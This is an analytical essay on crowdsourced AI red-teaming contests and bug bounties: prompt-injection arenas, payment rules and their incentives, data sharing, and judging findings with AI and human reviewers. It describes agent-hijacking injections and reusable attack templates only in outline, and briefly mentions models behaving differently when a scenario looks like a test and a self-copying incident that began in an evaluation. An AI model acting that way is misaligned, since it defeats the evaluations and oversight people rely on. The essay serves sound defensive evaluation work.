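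There is some evidence that contestants found effective methods and reused them. Several lines became steeper after about 4,000 attempts, which may have been when this reuse began. The lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 bent sharply when contestants discovered templates that worked across many scenarios.

A study of automated attackers shows why the distinction matters for fixing a model. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities ran two attack programs against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three new kinds of attack.

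The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attacks succeeded against it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. A difference that small could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They think the attack programs kept rewording a few tricks, so the thousands of extra successes added little. The study had no human contestants, who may vary their methods more, but a contest that counts successes gives them a similar reason to repeat what works.

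The researchers responded by sorting attacks by technique and rewarding the program for finding new techniques. Competition organisers could plot a second line that rises only when someone uses a technique not yet used on that model. If this line flattened while people were still trying hard, that would be some evidence that the crowd had found most of what it could. Deciding when two attacks use the same technique is difficult, because a broad definition would make the line flatten early and a narrow one would keep it rising almost indefinitely.

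### The 2026 rounds

Dziemian and colleagues promised to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Gray Swan has held rounds more often than that. Beam's technical report lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn reports that it offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the 2025 Arena's pool, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November. Beam took part, but its technical report describes the contest as still in progress and gives no results.

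Indirect Prompt Injection Black targets what Beam's report calls production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to tools in a real product. This should make the results more relevant to customers than tests of bare models with their filters off, but it will also make them difficult to compare with earlier rounds. If the success rate of attacks on one company's agent falls from 1% to 0.2%, the model may have improved, the surrounding software may have blocked more attacks, or the new scenarios may be harder for attackers. Organisers could separate these explanations by including one older model, in its original software, in every round.

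### Who receives the attacks

Organisers don't usually publish every successful attack, since criminals could reuse them. After the spring contest, the co-sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks. The paper's plan was to publish test cases and keep a private leaderboard, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. Seven of the 22 models remained anonymous at their developers' request, and all seven ranked ninth or lower. The organisers got these companies' cooperation, but the public couldn't tell which of their models had done poorly.

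The Arena shared its data more selectively. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI received everything. The public received the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had not worked on any closed model. Outsiders can also ask the organisers to run the full collection of attacks against a model.

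This seems a sensible compromise because governments can compare all the models, developers can fix their own, and criminals get little that works on leading products. The main drawback is that independent researchers can't check most of the published success rates. Also, because some attacks transfer between models, a developer that didn't take part may have the same weakness as one that did, and nothing in the published arrangement ensures that anyone warns it.

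The attacks have commercial value too. Gray Swan told contestants in 2025 that it didn't train its own defences on their attacks. Beam's report says that Shade, the automated attacker that Gray Swan uses to test clients' models, learned partly from techniques found in the Arena. The two statements are compatible because Shade attacks models rather than defending them. But contestants may not have expected their work to help build a program that competes with them, so organisers should state such uses plainly in the rules.

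### Contests that judge written reports

OpenAI took a different approach in 2025 with a $500,000 challenge on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Entrants tested a single model, gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are public, and submitted written accounts of up to five previously unknown flaws. Judges assessed the accounts, and entrants earned nothing extra for repeating a successful attack.

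This format can't produce an attack success rate, because anyone could download the model and test it privately, so there was no record of how many attempts failed. The number of reported flaws is also a poor guide to how many the entrants found, because of the limit of five. Somebody who found 12 would have submitted the best five. The results can't rank models either, because there was only one target.

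In return, entrants could look for problems that the organiser hadn't thought of. A Gray Swan contestant has to cause a specified harmful action in a specified scenario, so someone who notices that the model behaves differently when a scenario looks like a test has nowhere to submit that important finding. In a contest for written reports, it could win a prize if the entrant shows that it is real and that others can reproduce it. The 2024 DEF CON challenge on OLMo worked in a similar way.

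The better format depends on what the sponsor wants to know:

| Question | Suitable format | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several models best resists a known kind of attack? | Counting successes, with model names hidden | Every model faces the same tasks and many attempts. |
| Has a new version become safer? | Counting successes, with both versions in the same contest | Results from different contests aren't comparable. |
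| Can anybody make the agent cause a particular harm? | Counting the scenarios that someone breaks | One confirmed success answers the question. |
| Does the model have kinds of flaw that nobody has listed? | Written reports | Fixed scenarios restrict the search to known problems. |
| How often will ordinary users encounter a flaw? | Neither | Contestants are trying to cause failures and ordinary users mostly aren't. |

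For the customer-service agent, the two formats would work best in sequence. Reviewers could first submit written reports on any way the agent breaks its policy. The organiser could then turn the valid reports into scenarios, such as an improper refund or a leaked address, and let a second group attack both the original agent and the repaired version. The first stage would reveal kinds of failure the developer overlooked, and the second would show how much harder those failures are to cause after the repairs.

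## Rewards and the behaviour they produce

A competition that counts successful attacks encourages reviewers to repeat whatever works, while judging written submissions encourages them to polish a few reports. A sponsor that pays for findings also has to decide what earns a reward, how large it is, and who gets it when several people report the same flaw. Reviewers who want money will search where these rules make it profitable, which may not be where the worst flaws are.

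### Six payment rules

| Rule | How it works | What a reviewer who wants money will do |
|---|---|---|
| Price per finding | The sponsor pays a set amount for each valid finding, usually more for a severe one. | Look for whatever pays most per hour, and leave when the easy flaws are gone. |
| Shared prize pool | Reviewers divide a fixed sum according to what they found. | Pick contests with few strong rivals, and submit anything that might earn a share. |
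| First finder only | Later reports of the same flaw earn nothing. | Hurry, and avoid places where many others are looking. |
| Split among duplicate finders | Everyone who reports the same flaw shares its reward. | Report common flaws too, but prefer ones that others will miss. |
| Flat pay for time | Reviewers earn a daily or hourly rate whatever they find. | Work the agreed hours and try to get hired again. |
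| Reputation alone | Reviewers earn public credit or a place on a leaderboard. | Choose famous targets and dramatic flaws that could lead to paid work. |

Sponsors can combine these rules. Hats Finance, for example, offered a fixed pool in its contests but rewarded only the first report of each flaw.

The main difference between a set price and a shared pool is who bears the uncertainty. In the invented example, if 276 of the 1,000 findings are valid and earn equal shares of the $100,000, each pays about $362. If only 20 are valid, each pays $5,000. Reviewers can't know how much a valid finding will pay until the contest ends. With a set price of $362, they would know in advance, but the developer could owe anything from nothing to $362,000. Some bounties leave reviewers uncertain too. huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* page advertises up to $3,000 for flaws in the files that store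 AI models, but the amount is decided subjectively in each case.

The rule for duplicate reports mostly affects how quickly reviewers submit. Suppose ten reviewers would all find the same $1,000 flaw. If only the first finder is paid, each has about a one-in-ten chance of $1,000, and spending an extra day on the report could lose them the whole reward. If they split it, each gets $100 and nobody needs to hurry. Hurrying is useful in an ongoing bounty because the developer can fix the flaw sooner. In a competition where the developer leaves the model unchanged until the end, it is less useful and may just lead to worse reports.

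Flat pay lets a sponsor direct the search, for instance by asking someone to spend a week testing refunds in Indonesian, but it pays reviewers the same whether or not they work carefully. Reputational rewards cost the sponsor almost nothing but work badly with a nondisclosure agreement, since reviewers can't gain much credit for a jailbreak they aren't allowed to mention.

Money isn't the only motive. In a 2023 report on AI safety bounties, the think tank Rethink Priorities noted that learning new skills repeatedly came above money in HackerOne's surveys of its users, and that fewer than 1% of its accounts had ever earned a cash prize. But Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) found in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* that rewards were among the most important motives for bug hunters. These results may be compatible, because most people with an account are probably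 beginners or hobbyists, while the few who find many flaws may depend on the income.

### Why more entrants can mean shallower searches

The standard economic model of a contest is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In it, n reviewers compete for one prize V. Each chooses how much effort to spend, measured in dollars, and wins with a probability equal to their share of the total effort. If reviewer i spends xᵢ and the others together spend X, the expected profit is:

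V × xᵢ ÷ (xᵢ + X) − xᵢ

Spending another dollar is worthwhile as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected prize. The reviewer therefore stops when V × X ÷ (xᵢ + X)² = 1. If all the entrants are equally good, they all spend the same amount x, so X = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives:

- effort per entrant = (n − 1)V ÷ n²
- effort of all entrants together = (n − 1)V ÷ n

If the example's $100,000 were a single prize, ten entrants would spend $9,000 each, or $90,000 in total. A hundred entrants would spend $990 each, or $99,000 in total, so ten times as many entrants would do only 10% more work.

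If an hour of a reviewer's time is worth $50, each of the ten would search for 180 hours and each of the hundred for about 20. Everyone in the small contest could then reach a flaw that takes 60 hours to find, but nobody in the large one could. Larger crowds also repeat more of the preparation. If every entrant needs ten hours to learn how the customer-service agent works, ten entrants have $85,000 worth of effort left for searching, while a hundred have only $49,000.

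A large, varied crowd should still do well when an agent has many different flaws that are easy to find, but badly when the important flaws take weeks to find.

Rethink Priorities estimated that traditional bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. At that rate, the $100,000 competition would draw 2,000 people, and under the model each should put in about $50 worth of work, or one hour. Real contests have similar ratios. The smart-contract contest of November 2026 offered about $56 per entrant, and Gray Swan's Arena about $86.

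But contestants clearly don't all do an hour's work. The top 50 participants in the Arena averaged about 4,800 attempts each. The model's assumptions fail in several ways:

- **Entrants differ in skill.** If two equal reviewers compete for $100,000, each spends $25,000. If one of them achieves three times as much per dollar, each spends only $18,750, and the stronger one wins three times out of four. The weaker reviewer has less hope of winning, so the stronger one needs less effort to stay ahead. In a larger field, the weakest do best by staying out.
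- **There are usually several prizes.** A pool that rewards many findings is more like a set of small contests, and a reviewer can choose the less crowded ones. This spreads the search more widely than a single prize would.
- **Findings aren't interchangeable.** The developer wants as many different serious flaws as possible, whereas the model measures only effort. If a hundred people find the same data leak, most of their effort is wasted.

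*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) uses a model closer to bug hunting. Each person decides only whether to search for a single object, such as a software flaw, and one of those who find it wins the prize. The paper shows that inviting more people can make it less likely that anyone finds the object.

Inviting a second reviewer can make it less likely that anyone searches for a flaw, as in this extreme example of my own. A flaw carries a $10,000 prize, and anyone who does $8,000 worth of work is certain to find it. A single invited reviewer will do the work and net $2,000. If two are invited and both search, each can expect $5,000 in prize money, a loss of $3,000 after the work, so neither wants to search if the other will. If they can't coordinate, the equilibrium is for each to search with a probability of 40%, which leaves a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that nobody searches.

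However many people the organiser invites, they may all miss the flaw unless some can search at no cost or enjoy searching for its own sake. Suppose that searching costs $1,000 and has a 20% chance of success. Eight searchers would receive an average of about $1,040 each from the $10,000 prize, but nine would receive about $962, which is less than they spent. If entry stops at eight, there is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that they all miss the flaw.

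Gersbach and colleagues also find that a single winner-takes-all prize gives the best chance of success in their model. Their model has just one thing to find, so this result doesn't mean that a competition on an AI model should have only one prize.

### What happens in real bug bounties

Some of the best evidence on raising rewards comes from Google, which in July 2024 increased the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

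The average payment per bug rose by 177%, to about $4,200, and the number of bugs per month rose by 37%, from about 35 to 48. Economists summarise such a response as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in bugs found ÷ percentage change in reward

Here it is 37 ÷ 177, or about 0.2, so doubling the reward would bring in roughly a fifth more bugs.

The response was much stronger for the most sensitive targets. The published rates imply about six top-tier bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. The elasticity is therefore about 7, although with so few bugs the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 32. The number of bugs with exceptionally good reports tripled. But the number of bugs that Google rated high or critical in severity rose by only 55%, even though the average payment for them more than tripled.

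Higher pay therefore seems to have changed what people looked for more than how much they found. The share of bugs in the second-lowest tier fell by about half. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, and most never found a bug, but they now included a small group who were very productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that Google's bounty hunters include both professionals, who respond to pay, and people who come across a bug while using a product, who respond to pay much less.

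Most of the study's authors worked at Google, and statistical tests for a sudden jump in the total in July 2024 were inconclusive. Leaving out bugs in Google's cloud products removed the overall increase, but not the increase in top-tier bugs. Two Google programmes that kept their published rewards the same showed no significant increase, which supports the study. I think there is fairly good evidence for a shift towards valuable targets, but only weak evidence for more bugs overall.

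Bounty programmes also tend to find fewer bugs as they age. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme would get about 40% as many bugs in its 50th week as in its fifth.

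An individual's expected payoff within one programme also fell with each discovery. The chance of making a k-th discovery fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while the total reward grew in proportion to k^1.40, so the expected payoff was proportional to k^−0.45. By the tenth discovery, it was about 35% of its starting value. Across all programmes, the payoff rose slightly with each discovery. Hunters therefore had good reason to switch programmes, and they apparently did. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing one.

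Programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. This need not conflict with the contest model, in which a larger crowd adds little effort, since that model has a fixed prize pool and a bounty pays extra for extra discoveries. Programmes with many flaws or high rewards probably also attract more hunters, so the hunters probably didn't cause all of the difference. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) analyses a theoretical model of bounties in which individual effort does fall as more hackers look for the same type of flaw.

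Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new hunters rather than working harder to keep the old ones, and drawing attention to major updates. This advice suits AI models, which change often. A developer might get more from four short rounds, each after a major update, than from one bounty that runs unnoticed all year.

Both studies used data from before AI tools became common in bug hunting. When a report takes almost no effort to write, paying per finding also rewards people for submitting many doubtful ones. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that the code-hosting platform GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports.

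### Nobody pays for an empty search

Suppose a reviewer spends three weeks trying to cheat a customer-service agent out of refunds and fails. The failure is useful to know about because it means the obvious tricks probably don't work. But under most payment rules the reviewer earns nothing for it, and so has no reason to write it up. The developer then can't tell whether 50 people searched that part of the product or nobody did.

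Organisers who host the model can log every attempt, as Gray Swan does. The logs contain what people typed, but not the ideas they considered and rejected.

The simplest remedy is to pay some reviewers to search, regardless of what they find. The developer in the example could reserve $20,000 of the pool and pay 20 reviewers $1,000 each to search an assigned part of the agent and document what they tried. But a reviewer could work for one hour and claim to have worked for 20.

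*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) analyses a bounty in which the organiser plants flaws and chooses their prizes and difficulty, so that searching pays even if there are few real flaws. Planted flaws could also expose a reviewer who claims to have searched thoroughly but missed an easy one. An error would be straightforward to plant in the shop's refund tool but harder to plant in a language model's behaviour, because the extra training could change the model in other ways.

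### Paying for judgements that nobody can check

Some safety questions have no answer that an organiser can verify. Suppose the customer-service agent replies to a complaint with a joke about the customer's accent, and the developer wants to know whether the joke is demeaning. If reviewers earn a flat fee per answer, someone who wants money will click at random. If reviewers earn money for agreeing with the majority, they will give whatever answer they expect to be popular.

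Peer prediction is a way of rewarding honest answers without knowing the right one. It uses each reviewer's answer to forecast what another reviewer will say, and pays according to how accurate the forecast is. Suppose the organiser knows the following from past reviews:

- Reviewers call 20% of such replies demeaning.
- When one reviewer thinks a reply is demeaning, there is a 60% chance that a second one will too.
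- When one reviewer thinks a reply is fine, there is a 10% chance that a second one will find it demeaning.

An answer of "demeaning" therefore becomes a forecast of p = 0.6, and "fine" becomes p = 0.1. The organiser picks a second reviewer at random and pays the first one $10 × (1 − (y − p)²), where y is 1 if the second reviewer says "demeaning" and 0 if not. If the second reviewer is honest, the average payments are:

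| What the reviewer really thinks | Pay for saying "demeaning" | Pay for saying "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| The joke is demeaning | $7.60 | $5.10 |
| The joke is fine | $6.60 | $9.10 |

An honest answer pays more on average in both rows. For example, someone who finds the joke demeaning and says so has a 60% chance of $8.40 and a 40% chance of $6.40, which averages $7.60.

The weakness of this payment scheme is that reviewers can collude. If they all agree to say "fine" every time, each earns $9.90 per answer without reading anything, whereas honest reviewers average $8.80. The organiser would see only that their answers matched.

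The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT devised, doesn't require the organiser to know these probabilities in advance. Each reviewer gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

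The average prediction is a geometric mean. If 30% of reviewers call the joke demeaning and the average prediction was 15%, that answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the other 70% call it fine and the average prediction was 84%, that answer scores about −0.18. A minority opinion can therefore earn more than the majority opinion.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the joke demeaning will usually give a higher estimate of how many people share that view than others will. To that person, the honest answer therefore seems the most likely to be surprisingly common. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if there are many reviewers, they start from similar beliefs and the others are honest too.

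It is also open to collusion. If everyone predicts that 5% of reviewers will say "demeaning", but 20 out of 100 secretly agree to say it, their answer scores log 4, or about 1.39. Some blockchain schemes make participants stake deposits that they can lose for cheating, but someone still has to detect the cheating.

The same problem could arise without a conspiracy if most reviewers ask the same language model for its opinion, because their answers would then agree for reasons unrelated to the joke. Even honest reviewers may all wrongly believe that the joke is harmless if none of them has the accent in question. I'd use these methods to discourage careless answers, but not to settle whether something is harmful.

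### What OpenAI pays for

Developers have mostly avoided paying for disputed judgements. When OpenAI launched a security bounty in 2023, it told people to report safety problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported the company's explanation that these problems "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't discrete bugs it can fix directly.

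The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 partly reverses that policy. Besides prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, it covers:

- agents that take disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or cause some other plausible and material harm
- outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning
- ways around account controls, such as suspensions and limits on automated use.

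General jailbreaks remain outside the scope, including ones that only make a model rude or get it to repeat what a search engine would easily find. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can take discrete steps to fix them. These rules make findings easier to judge, but they exclude much of what people mean by AI safety. For example, a reviewer might show that a model gradually encourages a user's delusions over a hundred messages, which might be very harmful but have no discrete fix. Two of the three items in the list also protect OpenAI's business at least as much as they protect the public.

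Rewards are also higher for security flaws. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the safety programme paid up to $7,500 for flaws in agents, when the security bounty's maximum was $100,000. In March 2025, OpenAI had raised the security maximum from $20,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. It raised the maximum again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, gives the new base rewards as up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones.

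If the safety maximum is still $7,500, the top security payout is now about 23 times as high. Someone who can find both kinds of flaw will probably look for security flaws. One reason for a gap is that a single security flaw can expose every user's data. Another is that security researchers have other buyers, and Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy exploits tend to offer far more than bounties do. OpenAI also pays up to $50,000 in its private biological bounty, so it doesn't treat every safety finding as minor. Even so, $7,500 seems low for a reliable way to hijack a widely used agent.

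The November changes also included a multiplier for high-quality reports, a five-tier loyalty scheme and short campaigns that paid extra for testing new features. The multiplier should discourage hasty reports, and the campaigns fit the finding that discoveries peak soon after a launch. The loyalty scheme is more debatable, because Maillart and colleagues would rather focus on newcomers, but much of the increase in top-tier bug discoveries at Google came from veterans. Paying veterans to stay probably makes sense if they keep moving to new targets.

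Besides offering bounties, OpenAI announced a security sprint on 2 November in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences alongside its staff. Such a firm can search where the company asks it to, whether or not searching there is likely to earn a bounty.

### The 2023 proposal for AI safety bounties

Rethink Priorities wrote its report in the first half of 2023, when few such programmes existed. It drew on interviews with staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, HackerOne and other organisations, and concluded that AI safety bounties were worth trying. It recommended three formats, in this order:

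| Format | Reviewers | Prizes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body defines dangerous capabilities and pays people who demonstrate them | Anyone, through public access | $1,000 to $1 million | $500,000 and four months' work |
| A developer's panel judges open-ended submissions | Anyone, through public access | $100 to $10,000 | $50,000 and six weeks' work |
| Trusted reviewers test a private system for a week | About 20 vetted people | Up to $100,000 | $260,000 and four months' work |

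These costs are rough guesses. The tasks listed for the vetted format, for example, add up to six months' work, not four.

The report prefers the first format mainly because skilled people know what will win when the criteria are precise, which makes large prizes possible. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits for feedback that a panel found novel or useful, and it drew 1,500 entries. One researcher thought that none of the entries taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, mostly because of how the contest was set up. People could submit single examples, but a set of examples pointing to one problem would have been more informative. One person's opinion of one contest with small prizes is weak evidence against panels in general.

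The case for very large prizes also has a problem, because Rethink Priorities expected nobody to win the top ones. If reviewers expect the same, a $1 million prize won't attract much effort. With a 1% chance that anyone wins it and 100 equally good entrants, it is worth an average of $100 to each. The smaller prizes for near misses would have to motivate most of the searching.

Adam Gleave, the head of the research organisation FAR AI, suggested what seems a more promising variant for the panel format. A reviewer proposes a problem to investigate, and before the work begins, the organiser sets the payment for demonstrating it. The reviewer then knows how much a success will pay, and the organiser doesn't have to think of every kind of flaw in advance. If the organiser keeps the accepted proposals, it also has a partial record of what people searched for, including the searches that found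 nothing.

Rethink Priorities expected safety bounties to be less successful than ordinary bug bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix. It also worried that developers would require secrecy, so that bounties would draw people away from publishing examples that might alert the public. It was most doubtful about bounties for more capable models, because reviewers might cause an accident while trying to bring out a dangerous ability, or spread knowledge that helps others misuse it. It therefore recommended reviewing the risks every year and stopping the bounties if the risks became too great.

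Alex Rice of HackerOne replied that well-resourced criminals will find dangerous uses anyway, so it is better for well-intentioned people to find them first. That argument is good when the danger comes from misuse of a released model, which criminals can already search for such uses, but it is much weaker when the test itself could do the damage. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a model that copies itself across the internet, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI was running. Offering the public up to $1 million to bring out such abilities now looks more dangerous than it did in 2023. For the most capable agents, I would reverse the report's ranking and start with a small vetted group in a sealed environment.

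## Judging findings: errors, duplicates and manipulation

Every payment rule requires someone to decide which findings deserve a reward. In the invented example, 1,000 findings about the customer-service agent still need to be judged. Accepting an invalid finding wastes the developer's money, and rejecting a valid one leaves a real flaw in place.

### What makes a finding valid

A finding normally has to meet four conditions:

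1. It is in scope, meaning that the behaviour breaks a policy the review covers.
2. Someone else can reproduce it.
3. It is new, so nobody has already reported the same flaw.
4. It matters enough to be worth fixing.

Bounties for ordinary software use the same conditions, but each is harder to apply to a language model.

Scope is harder to judge because policies for AI systems are vague and organisations differ on what they cover. GitHub tells bounty hunters that prompt injection through content a user chose to give an AI tool is generally the user's responsibility, while OpenAI's safety bounty pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. One company could therefore reward much the same attack that the other rejects. The customer-service agent's policy is also incomplete, because it forbids refunds outside the shop's rules, but those rules may not mention a $5 refund offered as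 an apology for late delivery.

Reproducing a finding is difficult even in software. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team uses AI agents to look for bugs. The team counts a reported bug as a finding only if a self-contained program triggers the failure in the real code and runs for someone who didn't write it. Even then, the bug may not be real, because some crashes happen only in a developer's test version of the software, and some demonstrations start from an internal value that no real input could produce.

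Findings are also hard to judge because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, up to half of the accepted attacks on the Claude and GPT models failed on a rerun. An attack that works half the time still exposes a serious flaw, so a failed rerun doesn't invalidate the finding. But the organiser needs a rule for how often an attack must succeed to count.

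An organiser might adopt OpenAI's rule that an injection must work at least half the time, and run each attack ten times. An attack with a true success rate of 60% would then fail the test about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass about 15% of the time. With 100 runs per attack, both error rates would fall to 2% or less, but testing 1,000 findings would take 100,000 runs.

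Novelty is also easier to judge in software, where two reports are usually duplicates if one repair fixes both. Retraining a model is a much less clear test, because it may block one attack, both or neither, and change other behaviour as well. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues identified one contestant's template that worked in 21 scenarios. An organiser could count that as one flaw, because there was one template, or as 21, because the agent did a different harmful thing in each scenario. The choice could greatly affect what the contestant earns.

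In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with programs to reproduce them, to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on the blog of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned of. So 41 of the 45 described a real problem, but only 11% were valid as security findings. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, because the project had recently raised its bar for low-severity ones.

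The same words from a language model can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. Detailed advice on drug doses may be exactly what a nurse needs but dangerous for a suicidal teenager. A reviewer who reports such advice as a finding cannot attach a program that shows which of them is likely to be asking.

### Programs, AI judges and human appeals

Human judges are slow and expensive, so organisers of large contests let software judge first. In the Arena, a program (the tool judge) checked the agent's actions, and a language model (the prompt judge) checked its final answer. The prompt judge scored the answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and every score had to exceed 7.

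Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge. The prompt judge didn't see the attacker's text, which presumably made it harder for an attacker to influence the judge as well as the agent.

The tool judge should rarely be wrong about whether the agent took the exact action in the rules, though it could miss a different action that does the same harm. The prompt judge's decisions are more open to doubt. The organisers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the Arena's data. A 7 counts as a success in their example scoring guides, but the paper's threshold is a score above 7, so it isn't clear whether attacks that scored exactly 7 counted as successes. Dziemian and colleagues don't appear to report how often either judge was wrong, or how much a different threshold would have changed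 the success rates.

In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute could rule on appeals against the automated judges, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, and a government body is better placed to decide appeals than a sponsor whose own model is under attack. But appeals only correct wrongly rejected attacks, because nobody appeals a mistake in their own favour. The published count of successes is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The organisers seem to have had some doubts, because they ran a stricter AI judge over the successful attacks before choosing which to keep for their benchmark. A simple remedy would be for the human experts to check a random sample of accepted attacks as well.

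The best available data on error rates comes from software. Elastic, which makes search and security products, built an AI system to sort the reports that reach its bug bounty. In *Agents vs. agents*, Elastic says the system agreed with its human engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustment raised the system's precision, the share of the reports it accepts that are valid, from 52% to 68%. Even after tuning, human engineers had turned down about a third of the reports the system would have accepted.

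Elastic also found that early versions of its AI system repeated a report's own description of how serious it was, without checking it, in more than 30% of analyses. The company thinks human judges have the same weakness, which gives people who submit reports a reason to exaggerate. Elastic now runs a second AI review that scores each report before it is given the first review's answer. This is a good precaution, but Elastic is partly advertising its own workflow software, and it tested the system on old reports rather than new ones.

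Where a program can check a finding, it is a better judge than a language model. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, the first AI tool to top HackerOne's US leaderboard. The professor who leads XBOW's AI work credits the tool's success to confirming findings with fixed, predictable checks instead of asking a language model. Such checks would work for confirming that a model leaked an address, but not for deciding whether a joke is demeaning.

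### Why most accepted findings can be wrong

Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 findings on the customer-service agent are valid. An AI judge passes 90% of the valid findings and 10% of the invalid ones:

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Passed by the AI judge | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Left after human checking | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Only 45 of the 140 findings that pass are valid, or 32%, even though the judge is right 90% of the time. The other 95 are the tenth of the invalid findings that the judge wrongly passes. If 250 of the 1,000 findings had been valid, the same judge would have passed 225 valid findings and 75 invalid ones, so 75% of those passed would have been valid. A judge that worked well in one review can do badly in another where more of the submissions are invalid.

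The AI judge is still useful. Elastic estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, while its system costs about $2 per report. At those rates, people would need 500 to 1,000 hours to read all the findings in the example. Reading only the 140 that pass the AI judge would take them 70 to 140 hours, and the AI would cost about $2,000. If the human checkers make no mistakes, they remove the 95 invalid findings and keep the 45 valid ones.

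The other five valid findings are among the 860 that the AI judge rejected. A random sample of 100 rejected findings would have only a 46% chance of including even one of them. A second AI judge could help. If the two judges make independent mistakes and people read whatever either one passes, 99% of the valid findings get through, but people have to read about 230 findings instead of 140. Two judges built on the same language model will probably share many of their mistakes, which makes the second much less useful. Letting reviewers appeal may be the easiest way to recover a valid finding, because the reviewer who found the flaw knows where to look and wants the money.

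The example also shows why high agreement with human judges can mislead. A judge that rejected all 1,000 findings would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 50 valid ones. Organisers should publish the share of valid findings that the judge passes and the share of passed findings that are valid.

### The flood of AI-written findings

A language model can write a junk report for far less than its expected reward. If 50 valid findings share the example's $100,000, each earns $2,000, so a report with a 1% chance of being valid earns $20 on average.

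Rice reports in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. The valid share stayed at roughly 25%, which implies that valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700 a month and the rest from about 20,000 to 35,200. HackerOne sells help with sorting reports, so it has an interest in describing a large rise in useful ones, but curl's experience since the spring is consistent with its account. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, estimates in *Needle problem?* (2026) that good and bad submissions have both increased tenfold. He knows the industry well, but HackerOne's count is firmer evidence than his round number.

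In January 2026, the curl project ended its bug bounty because of the volume of worthless AI-written reports. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had first tried other measures. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which worked a little.

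By April, the worthless reports had almost stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all written with AI, and that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to around 15% or 16%. The end of the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money. Better AI models are another plausible cause, since maintainers of many other projects told him they saw the same trend. Either way, the project's problem changed from false reports to more true ones than a small team could handle. From 26 October, it asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, partly so that outsiders could help judge them. Attackers can also read these reports before the fix is out, which would make public submission much harder to justify for a working jailbreak.

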